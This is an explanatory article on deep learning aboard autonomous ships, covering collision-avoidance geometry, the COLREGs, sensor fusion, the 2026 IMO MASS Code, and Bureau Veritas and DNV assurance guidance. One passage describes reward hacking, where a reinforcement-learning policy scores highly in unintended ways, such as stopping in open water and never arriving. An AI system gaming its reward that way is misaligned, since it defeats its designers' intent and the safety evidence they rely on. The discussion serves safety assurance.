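# Deep learning in maritime autonomous surface ships: what it can do and how far its safety can be shown

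## How an autonomous ship navigates and which parts are learned

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The definition covers vessels ranging from fully crewed ships that leave a few tasks to software to ships with nobody aboard, on which software makes the decisions. Crewless and remotely operated ships are still few, though a growing number are completing trials, according to SWZ|Maritime's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships* (2026).

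Much of the software on these ships consists of rules and equations that people wrote and others can read. Other components are learned, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience. These include deep neural networks that recognise vessels, buoys and people in camera images and, in research, choose manoeuvres. Nobody can tell what a network will do with a new image by reading its internal numbers, so the case for its safety needs other kinds of evidence.

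A ship can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in voluntary use since 1 July 2026, divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoidance of collision and grounding, and execution of the route, any or all of which may run autonomously. An officer can be on the bridge of a MASS while software plans evasive turns, and the division of work between them can change between the open sea and the harbour approach. IMO's 2018 scheme instead assigned the whole ship to one of four levels, from decision support for a crew aboard to full autonomy. Ye, Li and colleagues (2023) judged in *Deep Learning in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that most ships were still at the lowest level.

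People remain responsible even for autonomous functions, because crew or remote operators must always be ready to take over. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* says this is hard to reconcile with the Code's definition of "autonomous", and questions whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice.

### One crossing encounter

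Suppose a ship, which the mariners aboard call "own ship", is steering north at 12 knots. Another ship, called the "target", is 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north, steering west at 9 knots. If both keep their course and speed, they will collide in 20 minutes.

The standard answer uses the closest point of approach, the smallest distance the two vessels will reach if neither changes course or speed. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the target's position relative to own ship and $\mathbf{v}$ the target's velocity minus own ship's velocity. After a time $t$ the vessels are $|\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{v}t|$ apart, and that distance is smallest at

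$$t_{\mathrm{CPA}} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{CPA}} = |\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{v}\,t_{\mathrm{CPA}}|.$$

A negative time means that the vessels are already drawing apart.

With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, $\mathbf{r}=(3,4)$ and $\mathbf{v}=(-9,0)-(0,12)=(-9,-12)$. Since $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}=-75$ and $|\mathbf{v}|^2=225$, the closest approach comes after a third of an hour, when $\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{v}/3=(0,0)$. The ships start 5 nautical miles apart and close at 15 knots, so they meet in 20 minutes. Until then, the target stays on the same compass bearing, about 037 degrees.

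The answer is only as accurate as the inputs. If the target is actually travelling at 10 knots, the predicted miss distance goes from zero to about a quarter of a nautical mile.

Now suppose the other vessel is a small boat on the same closing course, and nothing aboard own ship detects it until it is 0.5 nautical miles away. At 15 knots, that leaves 2 minutes. In that time the system has to confirm the detection, estimate the boat's course and speed, pick a manoeuvre and turn a heavy hull.

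### The rules of the road, and why they resist coding

The geometry of an encounter shows the danger of collision, but the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, determine who should move. The wording below follows the international text in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*.

Rule 5 requires a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means. Rule 7 requires every vessel to use all available means to determine whether there is a risk of collision. Risk is presumed if there is any doubt, or if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel stays steady. Vessels must not make assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information. Under Rule 8, action to avoid a collision should be positive, taken in ample time, and large enough for the other vessel to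 notice by eye or radar, and it should result in the vessels passing at a safe distance. A series of small alterations should be avoided.

Rules 13 to 17 assign the roles, and they apply only to vessels in sight of one another. (In fog, Rule 19 takes over and no vessel has the right to stand on.)

- Rule 13: an overtaking vessel keeps clear. Overtaking means coming up from more than 22.5 degrees abaft the other vessel's beam, that is, from well behind its side.
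- Rule 14: two power-driven vessels meeting head-on, or nearly so, both turn to starboard.
- Rule 15: when two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way, and avoids crossing ahead if circumstances allow.
- Rule 16: the give-way vessel takes early and substantial action.
- Rule 17: the other vessel, the stand-on vessel, keeps its course and speed. It may act once the give-way vessel is plainly failing to, and it must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone.

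Rule 2 qualifies all of these. It leaves the owner, master and crew liable for neglecting any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require, and it allows departures from the rules when immediate danger makes them necessary.

In the worked encounter the target lies on own ship's starboard bow, so own ship must give way. If own ship immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard and holds its speed, the distance at closest approach increases from zero to 1.6 nautical miles and own ship passes behind the target. Turning 30 degrees to port instead increases the distance to 1.8 nautical miles. A planner that compared only these distances would choose the port turn, which is wrong because it takes own ship across the target's bow.

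A programmer can encode that much, but the rest of the wording is harder. Of the rules just listed, only Rule 13 contains a number, 22.5 degrees. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) makes the general point that the 41 COLREGs were written for human seafarers and lack measurable quantities for judging whether a particular behaviour complied.

The 30-degree starboard turn gives a passing distance of 1.6 nautical miles if own ship makes it now, and 0.8 if it turns ten minutes later. Both turns avoid the collision, but whether the later one is in "ample time" and leaves a safe distance depends on the size of the ships, the sea room, the weather and the traffic behind them. Software needs a threshold, and any fixed threshold will be too large in a narrow strait and too small somewhere else. "Good seamanship" is harder to program because it is not a quantity.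 It refers to what competent mariners would do, including things that no rule lists. Rule 2 can also require a departure from the other rules, so a program that follows Rules 13 to 17 to the letter can still be in breach.

Researchers cope by narrowing the problem or softening the thresholds. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) covers only Rules 14 to 16, on the ground that Rule 6, on safe speed, and Rule 8 are particularly hard to quantify. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a fuzzy-logic method that replaces yes-or-no conditions with degrees between 0 and 1 and turns distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into graded advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". This avoids a sharp cut-off, but someone still has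 to choose the curves that set the degrees. A reported rate of COLREGs compliance therefore measures compliance with the researchers' numerical version of the rules.

### What a neural network is and how it learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A layer computes $\mathbf{h}=\phi(W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ hold the weights and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. The result, $\mathbf{h}$, is the input to the next layer. A deep network has many layers. Networks for images are often convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small block of weights at every position in the image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. An object detector outputs boxes, each with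 a class such as "buoy" and a confidence score, while a segmentation network assigns every pixel to a category such as water, sky or obstacle.

Supervised training sets the network's weights using labelled examples, in this case thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the ships. The network produces its own boxes, a loss function measures how far these are from the labels, and backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process over the whole collection many times. The weights come to reflect whatever patterns separate ships from background in those particular pictures. Some of these patterns may have little to do with ships, because no step in the training defines what a ship is.

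Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a function from the observed situation to a rudder, speed or course command, by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After each step the simulator returns a reward $r_t$, a number calculated from a formula that an engineer has defined. The reward might be positive for progress towards the destination and negative for a collision, a close pass or a breach of a coded rule. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The formula replaces the human labels of supervised training as the standard of correctness. If it rewarded only passing distance, the unlawful port turn above would score higher than the lawful starboard one, and a policy would learn to turn to port.

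Developers measure either kind of network on test data kept out of training. The score estimates accuracy only on new examples from the same source. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that most public maritime datasets come mainly from clear weather and are mostly ordinary colour images. A detector that finds 95 of every 100 ships in such a test set might find 90 in fog, or 20, and the test score can't be used to predict which. Images taken in fog are then out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike those the network was trained on. Policies have the same problem. The simulated target ships in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* move in straight lines with no randomness, so success against them is weak evidence that a policy can handle a fishing boat that turns without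 warning.

### From sensors to rudder

Engineers usually split the ship's task into navigation (working out where everything is), guidance (deciding where the ship should go) and control (getting it there). *Survey of Deep Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicles in Marine Environments* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) found researchers trying deep learning in all three. A much narrower range of uses has reached ships.

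| Link in the chain | Engineered methods | Deep learning | Standing of the learned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and recognition | Radar processing, AIS messages, electronic charts | Detection and segmentation in camera and thermal images | In commercial products |
| Fusion into tracks | Statistical matching, weighted averages, Kalman filters | Networks that match radar returns with image content | Mostly research |
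| Prediction | Straight-line extrapolation | Recurrent and graph networks trained on past traffic | Mostly research |
| Choice of manoeuvre | Coded rules, velocity obstacles, simulation of candidate turns | Policies from reinforcement learning | Mostly research |
| Steering | Feedback control with a model of the ship | Networks that estimate the ship's dynamics or issue commands | Mostly research |

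At 5 nautical miles, own ship detects the target by radar and through AIS, the Automatic Identification System, by which many ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. AIS positions are accurate to about 10 metres, but the messages are infrequent, sometimes drop out and come only from vessels with a working transmitter. Radar doesn't depend on transmissions from the target. S-band radar, which has a longer wavelength, works better in bad weather, while X-band radar resolves smaller objects. Both measure range much more precisely than direction. An angular resolution of 1 degree corresponds to about 160 metres sideways at 5 nautical miles. The electronic chart adds depths and fixed marks, and none of these three sources requires a trained model.

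Cameras can show what an object is, which these sources cannot. They do not measure distance directly, and haze, rain, glare and darkness degrade their images. Thermal cameras detect emitted heat, so they work at night, but at a lower resolution, typically 640 by 512 pixels. Recognising a hull in an image is easy for a person but very hard to put into equations, and products now use deep learning to do it. MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which two companies plan to add optical and thermal recognition to a bridge system that still relies mainly on radar, chart and AIS.

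The learned camera network adds little for the large ship at 5 miles, because radar and AIS would reveal that ship anyway. It matters more for the small boat at half a mile. That boat may carry no AIS, and radar can miss small, low targets at close range or among sea clutter, so the camera network may be the only source of a detection. Delay matters at that range, because an immediate 30-degree turn to starboard at 0.5 nautical miles gives a miss distance of about 290 metres, while the same turn one minute later gives about 150. Both figures assume a ship that changes course instantly, which no large ship does.

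Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives precise three-dimensional shapes, but its range is short, so it is suited to berthing and very close quarters. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit at 100 to 200 metres. On the unmanned vessel in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026), lidar was reliable only to 50 metres, and radar covered the water from there out to 1,612 metres. At the closing speed of the worked encounter, a gap of 200 metres closes in 26 seconds and a gap of 50 metres in 6 to 7 seconds.

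The next link turns separate detections into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position, course and speed. NavEYE, the shipboard system that Liu and colleagues built, shows how much of this work is still engineered. For every possible pair of an AIS report and a radar target it computes the differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course, collects them in a vector $\Delta$ and scales them by the expected error of each:

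$$D=\sqrt{\Delta^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}\Delta},$$

where $S$ holds the error variances. The system discards pairs with $D$ above a set limit, and a standard assignment procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, picks the one-to-one matching with the lowest total. It then averages the two positions with weights that depend on distance, since radar error grows with range while AIS error stays roughly constant. If one source drops out, the system blends the old estimate into the new one so that the track does not jump. Only after this does it attach the camera's detections to the tracks, by comparing bearing and distance.

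Matching can also be learned. The same researchers acknowledge that graph and attention networks represent the problem more richly, but these need labelled data and computing power that make real-time use aboard difficult. The engineered version has the advantage that an engineer can examine every step, but it has nothing to match if the camera network misses a boat that does not appear on radar or AIS.

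Prediction can be as simple as the closest-approach formula, which assumes that every ship holds its course and speed. That is often good enough for 20 minutes at sea, but it fails when the target is about to turn into a harbour channel or avoid a third ship. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step while carrying forward a summary of earlier steps, can learn such manoeuvres from years of AIS records. Some also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. Graph networks also represent how nearby vessels affect one another. Both kinds of network learn from AIS records, which are often sparse and noisy, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey. Small craft without transmitters leave no AIS records.

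The system uses the tracks and predictions to choose a manoeuvre. A rule-based planner classifies the encounter, here as a crossing with the target to starboard, and looks up the permitted responses. The velocity-obstacle method rules out every combination of own course and speed that would lead to a collision, including "north at 12 knots" in the worked encounter, and selects one of the rest. Another approach simulates a few candidate turns and speed changes, scores each for hazard and rule compliance, and chooses the best. Developers also combine such methods in layers, as in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019). All these methods depend on accurate tracks and correct assumptions about what the other ships will do.

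A reinforcement-learning policy replaces the explicit search with a single pass through a network. It can respond to complex traffic for which nobody has written a procedure, but its performance depends on which situations occurred in training and on whether the behaviour carries over from the simulator to the sea. The learned policies that Liu and colleagues cite come from academic studies. Some researchers have recently tried models that combine images with language for assessing risk and choosing manoeuvres, but mostly on clear-weather or simulated scenes, and these models tend to produce false details when the visual evidence is ambiguous. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) notes recent attention to reinforcement learning, but also renewed interest in velocity obstacles and potential fields (which treat hazards as if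 they repelled the ship), because these run fast enough for real-time use. It adds that researchers have paid far less attention to running aground than to collision.

The last step is steering. A controller compares the ship's actual heading and speed with the chosen ones and adjusts the rudder and engine to match them, usually using equations for how the hull responds. Those equations are hard to get right because wind and waves keep changing, and a ship handles differently as it burns fuel and its machinery wears. Researchers have trained networks to estimate the missing terms, or to control the vessel without an explicit model of it. However, Ye and colleagues found in 2023 that most applications on autonomous ships used traditional, model-based algorithms.

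## What the rules require of a learned component

A developer who wants a learned component to take over part of a ship's navigation has to persuade the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies. The MASS Code describes what such a ship should be able to do and how it should be approved, but not how well a neural network has to perform. Developers, flag states and classification societies (bodies that set technical rules for ships and check compliance, often on a flag state's behalf) have to settle that among themselves.

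### A voluntary code with a disputed timetable

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and governments have been able to apply it since 1 July. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept 2030 as its target for adoption, though its working group accepted that the date may need to be reconsidered.

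Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee agreed in May to hold one, but its working group ran out of time before discussing a framework, and there is still none in early December. The task passed to the next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

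The draft instructions for that session cover a reporting template, its data fields and a data repository, but do not mention learned components. This work will determine whether IMO has any figures on learned components when it writes the mandatory text. The template could produce a record that regulators can compare across fleets if it includes a field for vessels that the system failed to detect, rather than collecting only accidents and general impressions.

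The Code applies to cargo ships, so it leaves out passenger ferries and warships. Because it is voluntary, its clauses use "should" throughout.

### No error rate for perception

One of the Code's stated principles is technology neutrality. None of the Code's 44 definitions covers machine learning, neural networks or training data, and a hand-coded planner has to meet the same clauses as a reinforcement-learning policy. The chapters on particular functions set goals, such as safe navigation, and then list functional requirements and "expected performances" that are mostly expressed in words rather than numbers.

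The rules contain few numbers. The only one in the chapters on system design and software is a minimum of 30 days for keeping logged data. An annex suggests that an applicant might limit traffic density to "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", but leaves the applicant to choose X. No clause sets a numerical limit on how often a perception system may miss vessels or report ones that are not there.

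What the Code has instead is a comparison and a procedure. The comparison is with the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The procedure has five steps:

1. The applicant drafts a concept of operations, which describes the ship and its intended use, and a first risk assessment.
2. The flag state approves the preliminary design, together with a plan for verification and validation.
3. The applicant carries out the tests and simulations in that plan.
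4. The flag state gives final approval.
5. The ship operates, under any conditions attached to the approval.

The steps may overlap, and the applicant and the flag state agree on the evaluation criteria along the way.

Applying the comparison to a camera network requires knowing how often the network misses a boat that the ship must avoid, and how often a human look-out misses one in the same conditions. The Code gives neither rate, so two flag states could accept different miss rates for the same detector. A certificate also lapses when a ship changes flag, so its owner may have to argue the case again before officials who apply a different standard. During the committee's debate, delegations pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee such ships.

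Leaving the number out is defensible because the tolerable miss rate depends on how else the ship keeps a lookout. A camera network that supplements radar, AIS and an officer on the bridge can miss far more than one that is a crewless ship's only means of seeing a kayak, so a single figure would be too strict or too lax for one of them. But this defence holds only if somebody sets a figure for each case, and the Code calls only for agreed "criteria".

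### Noticing the limits

Clause 8.3.2.2 is the most directly relevant to learning. Under this clause, an autonomous system should operate within its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions it is designed for, and should be able to detect whether it is doing so.

Several other provisions depend on that detection. When one system leaves its ODD, the ship enters a degraded state but may carry on as long as the whole ship stays within its operational envelope. If fog blocks the cameras' view, for example, the ship might slow down and rely on radar. When the ship can no longer stay within the envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state, and if that fails, contingency plans take over. Alerts should reach the crew or remote operators when a critical system leaves its ODD or is about to.

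Applicants describe an ODD in terms that people and instruments can measure, but these terms may not show whether an input is familiar to a learned component. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a guidance note from the French classification society, gives visibility above 2 nautical miles as an example. A sensor can check the visibility, but not whether the network was trained on anything like a raft of oil drums drifting ahead in bright sunshine. If it was not, the image is an out-of-distribution input even though the ship is inside its written ODD. Detecting such inputs is a separate research problem, and the Code does not state whether 8.3.2.2 covers it.

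Bureau Veritas calls the worst case a "silent failure", in which a model fails without errors, alerts or detectable anomalies. If the network misses the raft in this way, nobody receives an alert and the ship never enters a degraded or fallback state, even though all those protections are in place.

### Taking over and overriding

Clause 8.7 calls for people who can understand the system's outputs, supervise it, check its decisions where appropriate and intervene. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they assume control. Neither the Code nor the COLREGs gives a figure for "ample time". In the earlier example of a small boat first detected at half a nautical mile, everything, including the person's part, had to happen within 2 minutes. If the network never reports the boat, nothing prompts the person to look for it.

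Clause 16.5 is easier to satisfy. The means of overriding an autonomous navigation system should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and immediate in effect. A developer can meet this without knowing what the network has learned, as long as the override command does not pass through the policy's own software. The override is also easy to test. A sample validation report in the Bureau Veritas note records an average response of 0.78 seconds to an operator's command, against a limit of 1 second. This figure does not include the time a person takes to realise that the system needs overriding, which can only be established with evidence about people.

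### Testing

Under clause 9.12, systems should go through detailed simulation and component, integration and system testing, with remote operators taking part in realistic cases before certification. An annex adds that the plan should consider boundary conditions, faults, and "incorrect and unexpected inputs". Simulation may contribute but should not take the place of full-scale testing.

The last condition matters a great deal for learned policies, because most of the evidence for them comes from simulators. A developer cannot get a ship approved on simulated encounters alone, however many there are. But the Code does not state how many full-scale encounters are enough, or which ones, and no full-scale programme will include many near-collisions. In practice, the sea trial can show that the simulator resembles the sea in the cases tried, and the safety argument for all other cases has to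 rely on the simulator. An agreed set of benchmark scenarios would at least let flag states compare applicants.

The Code allows a flag state to issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area once the applicant has tested the individual systems. The ship can then operate while full-scale testing continues. During that time it should have extra protection, such as a mode of operation different from the final one. For instance, an officer might use a learned collision-avoidance policy only for advice during the first season.

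### Explainable, robust and unbiased software

Chapter 10 sets out principles for all software on these ships, and clause 10.4 states that it should be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". Read strictly, this requirement is very difficult for deep networks to meet. A policy that orders 10 degrees of starboard rudder computes that number from thousands of weights, none of which represents a rule or a reason. Tools such as SHAP, which Bureau Veritas lists among its examples, estimate how much each input contributed to an output. They could indicate that the target's bearing counted for more than its speed, but an officer who asks why the ship turned wants a reason more like "the other ship was on our starboard side".

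The next sentence of the clause permits a milder reading. Transparency should ensure that the relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how developers built it, with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. A developer can meet that requirement for a neural network. The strict reading might exclude learned policies from collision avoidance altogether, while the milder one would mainly add paperwork. The Code does not specify which reading applies, so flag states will decide.

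Under clause 10.6, robustness means performing consistently "in a variety of circumstances", with testing throughout the software's life. The clause on bias is a single sentence stating that developers should prevent unintended bias. At sea, a more common worry than unfair treatment of people is a detector that works better on tankers than on dinghies because its training images contained more tankers. Bureau Veritas therefore includes unbalanced datasets and under-represented operating scenarios in its bias assessment.

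### Look-out and collision avoidance

The navigation chapter uses the term "situational awareness" where the COLREGs use "look-out". The system should continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation, interpret it and predict what comes next. The COLREGs also apply in full, so Rule 5 still requires a look-out by sight and hearing. The chapter does not address whether a camera and a neural network amount to "sight".

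For collision avoidance, the system should provide a means of complying with the COLREGs. Its decisions should be timely and based on an assessment of risk, and the manoeuvre should not create another situation with intolerable risk. Because of this last requirement, a policy can't be judged on one target at a time. For example, a turn that avoids a crossing ship but heads for a sandbank fails the requirement, even if it counted as a success in a simulator without sandbanks.

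### Why ordinary software standards fit badly

For the software principles, IMO lets developers use existing quality standards, and its list includes IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. This standard works well for a closest-approach alarm. An engineer writes a requirement that the alarm must sound if the predicted distance is under 0.5 nautical miles and the time is under 12 minutes. A programmer implements this in a few lines of code. A reviewer can trace the requirement to those lines and back, and a tester can try 0.49 and 0.51 nautical miles and see the output change.

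Nobody can define a requirement to detect every small boat within half a nautical mile in terms of pixels, so the developer collects images of small boats, and these become part of the requirement. If the images contain no kayaks, then in effect nobody has specified kayaks, even if the written requirement covers them. Reviewing the code does not reveal this gap, because the code only multiplies and adds, and it does so correctly whether or not the network recognises a kayak. The usual measure of test coverage, the share of program lines that the tests have run, does not reveal it either, because a single image runs practically all of them.

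This weakens the evidence that normally carries most of the weight. IEC 61508 has four levels of safety integrity. For a function in continuous use, even the lowest requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Testing alone can hardly demonstrate such a rate. If a component has a probability $p$ of failing in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, a tester needs

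$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \gtrsim \frac{3}{p}.$$

The same reasoning applied to hours gives about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years for one ship. Developers of conventional software do not run such tests either. They rely on a traceable chain from requirement to code and use testing to check it. Much of that chain is missing for a learned component, so showing that it is safe depends more on tests, which cannot provide enough evidence.

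A more modest target, such as showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 boat in 1,000, is feasible. It takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, provided that they are independent and resemble those the ship will meet. Both conditions are easy to violate. For example, a two-minute recording of one boat at 25 frames a second contains 3,000 images, but they are neither independent nor representative of the boats and conditions the ship will meet.

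Adding a second component is the traditional safeguard against an unreliable one, and the Code calls for redundant subsystems and independent layers of protection. This safeguard is also limited, because both components may fail in the same cases. If two detectors each miss 1 boat in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same boat 1 time in 10,000. But two networks trained on the same images tend to miss the same boats, so the combined rate may stay close to 1 in 100. Pairing a camera with radar is sounder because the two depend on different physics, although a low fibreglass boat in choppy, hazy conditions is hard for both to detect.

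### What Bureau Veritas expects to see

Classification societies have begun to describe the missing evidence. The Bureau Veritas note is the most specific of their texts discussed here, but it contains recommendations, not class rules. It lists 18 items of documentation for each system, in six groups: operational description, risk management, data, model development, system development and operation. It divides the work between a "provider", who develops the system, and a "deployer", who adapts, operates and supervises it.

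The items on data are the ones a conventional software standard lacks. Developers should record where each dataset came from, why they chose it, how they cleaned it and what biases they know of. Training images should not appear in the test set. People with relevant expertise should label the data, and others should check the labels. One worked example in the note describes 50,000 annotated images gathered mostly in daylight, and a set of AIS records in which smaller vessels are scarce. A reviewer who reads those two entries will know to question the applicant about small boats at night.

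The provider should report on the trained model's accuracy, robustness, reproducibility, confidence, security, complexity, explainability and interpretability. Each measure needs an acceptance criterion and a justification.

The note's sample evaluation report is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on the choice of criterion.

| Measure | Acceptable score | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
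| Overlap between predicted and true boxes | at least 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on deliberately disturbed inputs | at least 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs | at least 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

In the sample, all three results count as satisfactory because their means meet the threshold, but all three minimum scores fall below it. An average is suitable for fuel optimisation, but a collision happens in a single encounter, so the minimum is more informative for collision avoidance. The out-of-distribution score is also limited because it measures accuracy only on the unfamiliar inputs that someone thought to include.

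The deployer defines the acceptable range for the system's scores and should set up safeguards that act in operation when scores leave that range, when input data are poor or missing, or when the system behaves unexpectedly. The limits should be "as stringent as possible", and Bureau Veritas may question or reject them. It may, for example, find a maximum error rate of 0.3 insufficient. The note sets no limit of its own, and this example is the closest it comes. The system should log its scores, its confidence and the quality of its inputs. A sample log shows an error rate of 0.064 against a limit of 0.08, and confidence above a floor of 80%. It is not obvious how a ship could obtain the error rate, because calculating it requires knowing the right answers, and nobody labels the images at sea. Software could compare the camera's detections with radar and AIS, but if the camera missed a small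 boat that appeared on neither, the miss would not count as an error. The confidence score would not reveal the miss either, because an object detector assigns confidence only to the objects it detects.

The note also has items for reinforcement learning. Developers should document the agent's goals, the simulated environment and the reasons for the reward function, and guard against reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a policy rewarded for avoiding close passes might learn to stop in open water and never arrive. In service there should be "circuit breakers", bounds on where the agent may explore, and limits on how many novel actions it may take. These items go well beyond anything in the MASS Code, but they list topics for developers to address without setting tests. The note does not state, for instance, what would justify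 a reward function for COLREGs compliance.

The note does not cover cybersecurity, which Bureau Veritas treats in separate rules, or language models, which some researchers have tried for choosing manoeuvres. Its most important omission is the integration of learned systems into larger ones. For example, a detector that repeatedly loses a boat for three seconds may be harmless with a tracker that bridges the gaps, but dangerous with one that deletes the track and starts again. The flag state approves the ship as a whole, so the safety case still has to cover integration, even though the note gives no guidance on it.

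### DNV and the safety case

*AROS Class Notations*, from the Norwegian classification society DNV, classifies autonomous and remotely operated ships by function (navigation, engineering, operations and safety), mode (from remote control to full autonomy) and location of control (aboard, ashore or both). A ship with the notation AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC), for example, has decision support for navigation in some parts of a voyage and supervised autonomy in others, with control shared between ship and shore. The notations describe what a function does and who controls it, so a coded planner and a learned policy doing the same job would receive the same notation.

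The learned component falls under a separate DNV recommended practice for all industries, DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023). It explains how to develop requirements for a particular system and show compliance with them throughout the system's life. DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes the underlying method as stating claims, gathering evidence such as test results, simulations and monitoring logs, and connecting the two with an explicit argument.

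A developer might claim that the ship will detect small boats early enough to avoid them in daylight and good visibility. The evidence might be a miss rate on recorded images, a set of sea trials with a hired dinghy, and logs from a season in which the system only gave advice. The developer must then explain why the recorded boats resemble those on the intended route, and why detection at the measured range leaves this ship time to turn. Writing the argument down does not strengthen the evidence, but it helps a reviewer see which step is weak, which an accuracy score alone would not reveal.

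AMLAS, a general method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, gives this kind of argument a fixed order. The developer starts with the hazards of the whole system and uses them to set requirements for the learned component. Data requirements, training, verification of the trained model and deployment follow, and each of the six stages contributes part of the safety case. This restores some of the traceability that IEC 61508 assumes, although the link between the data and what the network has learned remains statistical. A reviewer can trace a requirement such as "detect small boats at dusk" to a stated number of dusk images and a test result on similar images, but not to a line of code.

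European law also applies to learned components, mostly indirectly. Bureau Veritas gives autonomous navigation as an example of a "high risk" use under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. For marine equipment, however, the Act as adopted in 2024 amends the Marine Equipment Directive, 2014/90/EU, rather than imposing its high-risk requirements directly. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for equipment on EU ships. The Act's requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy would therefore apply to a learned look-out system through a marine standard.

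### Frozen networks, learning networks and the dispute over certification

Everything so far assumes that the network aboard is the one the developer tested. Whether that is true depends on how the network changes after approval.

| After approval | What the test results describe | How the texts treat it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay fixed | The network aboard | Normal approval, then monitoring |
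| Developers retrain it ashore and install a new version | The old version, until they repeat the tests | Possibly an additional survey under the Code; new evaluation and validation reports under the Bureau Veritas note |
| It keeps learning at sea | A network that ceased to exist at the first update | Continuous supervision by a qualified expert under the Bureau Veritas note; no separate provision in the Code |

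A frozen network can still become less accurate as conditions change, for example when new types of craft appear, a lens ages or the ship moves to another route. But the function the network computes stays the same, so earlier test results still describe the network in use.

The rules are less clear about retraining. Under the Code, software updates can call for an additional survey if they may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a system. That list does not include accuracy, though it is not exhaustive. A retrained detector could meet all three criteria and find more boats at night, but miss some daytime boats that the old version found. Bureau Veritas calls for new approval when a change affects the operational context, and for all updates to go through the full cycle of checks. Its sample maintenance report describes a new detection model, trained to find small vessels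 better at night and in moderate fog, which the deployer installed in twelve and a half minutes, much less time than it would take to repeat the trials that supported the old model.

A certificate refers to a fixed system, but a system that learns at sea keeps changing after it is certified. A 2022 paper at the European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL) called it unrealistic to let a system learn within its certified capabilities, but allowed AI in components. This position leaves room for a camera network with fixed weights inside a system whose overall behaviour engineers can still bound.

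DNV is more optimistic. In its position paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, it argues that methods for managing AI risks already exist, but that they must be combined with the operational practices developers use to maintain models in service. Assurance then becomes a continuous process rather than a single approval. In a presentation for DNV, Hafver (2025) likewise proposes updating the assurance continuously or frequently to deal with changing systems. DNV sells assurance, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

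The two sides mostly agree about frozen components. Staged evidence (recorded data, then simulation, then supervised service) can plausibly support the safety case for a frozen detector that works alongside radar and a human look-out, because the miss-rate requirement is modest and other safeguards cover some of the misses. The same evidence is much weaker support for using the detector as the only look-out on a crewless ship, where the tolerable miss rate is far lower and proportionally more encounters are needed to show that the detector meets it.

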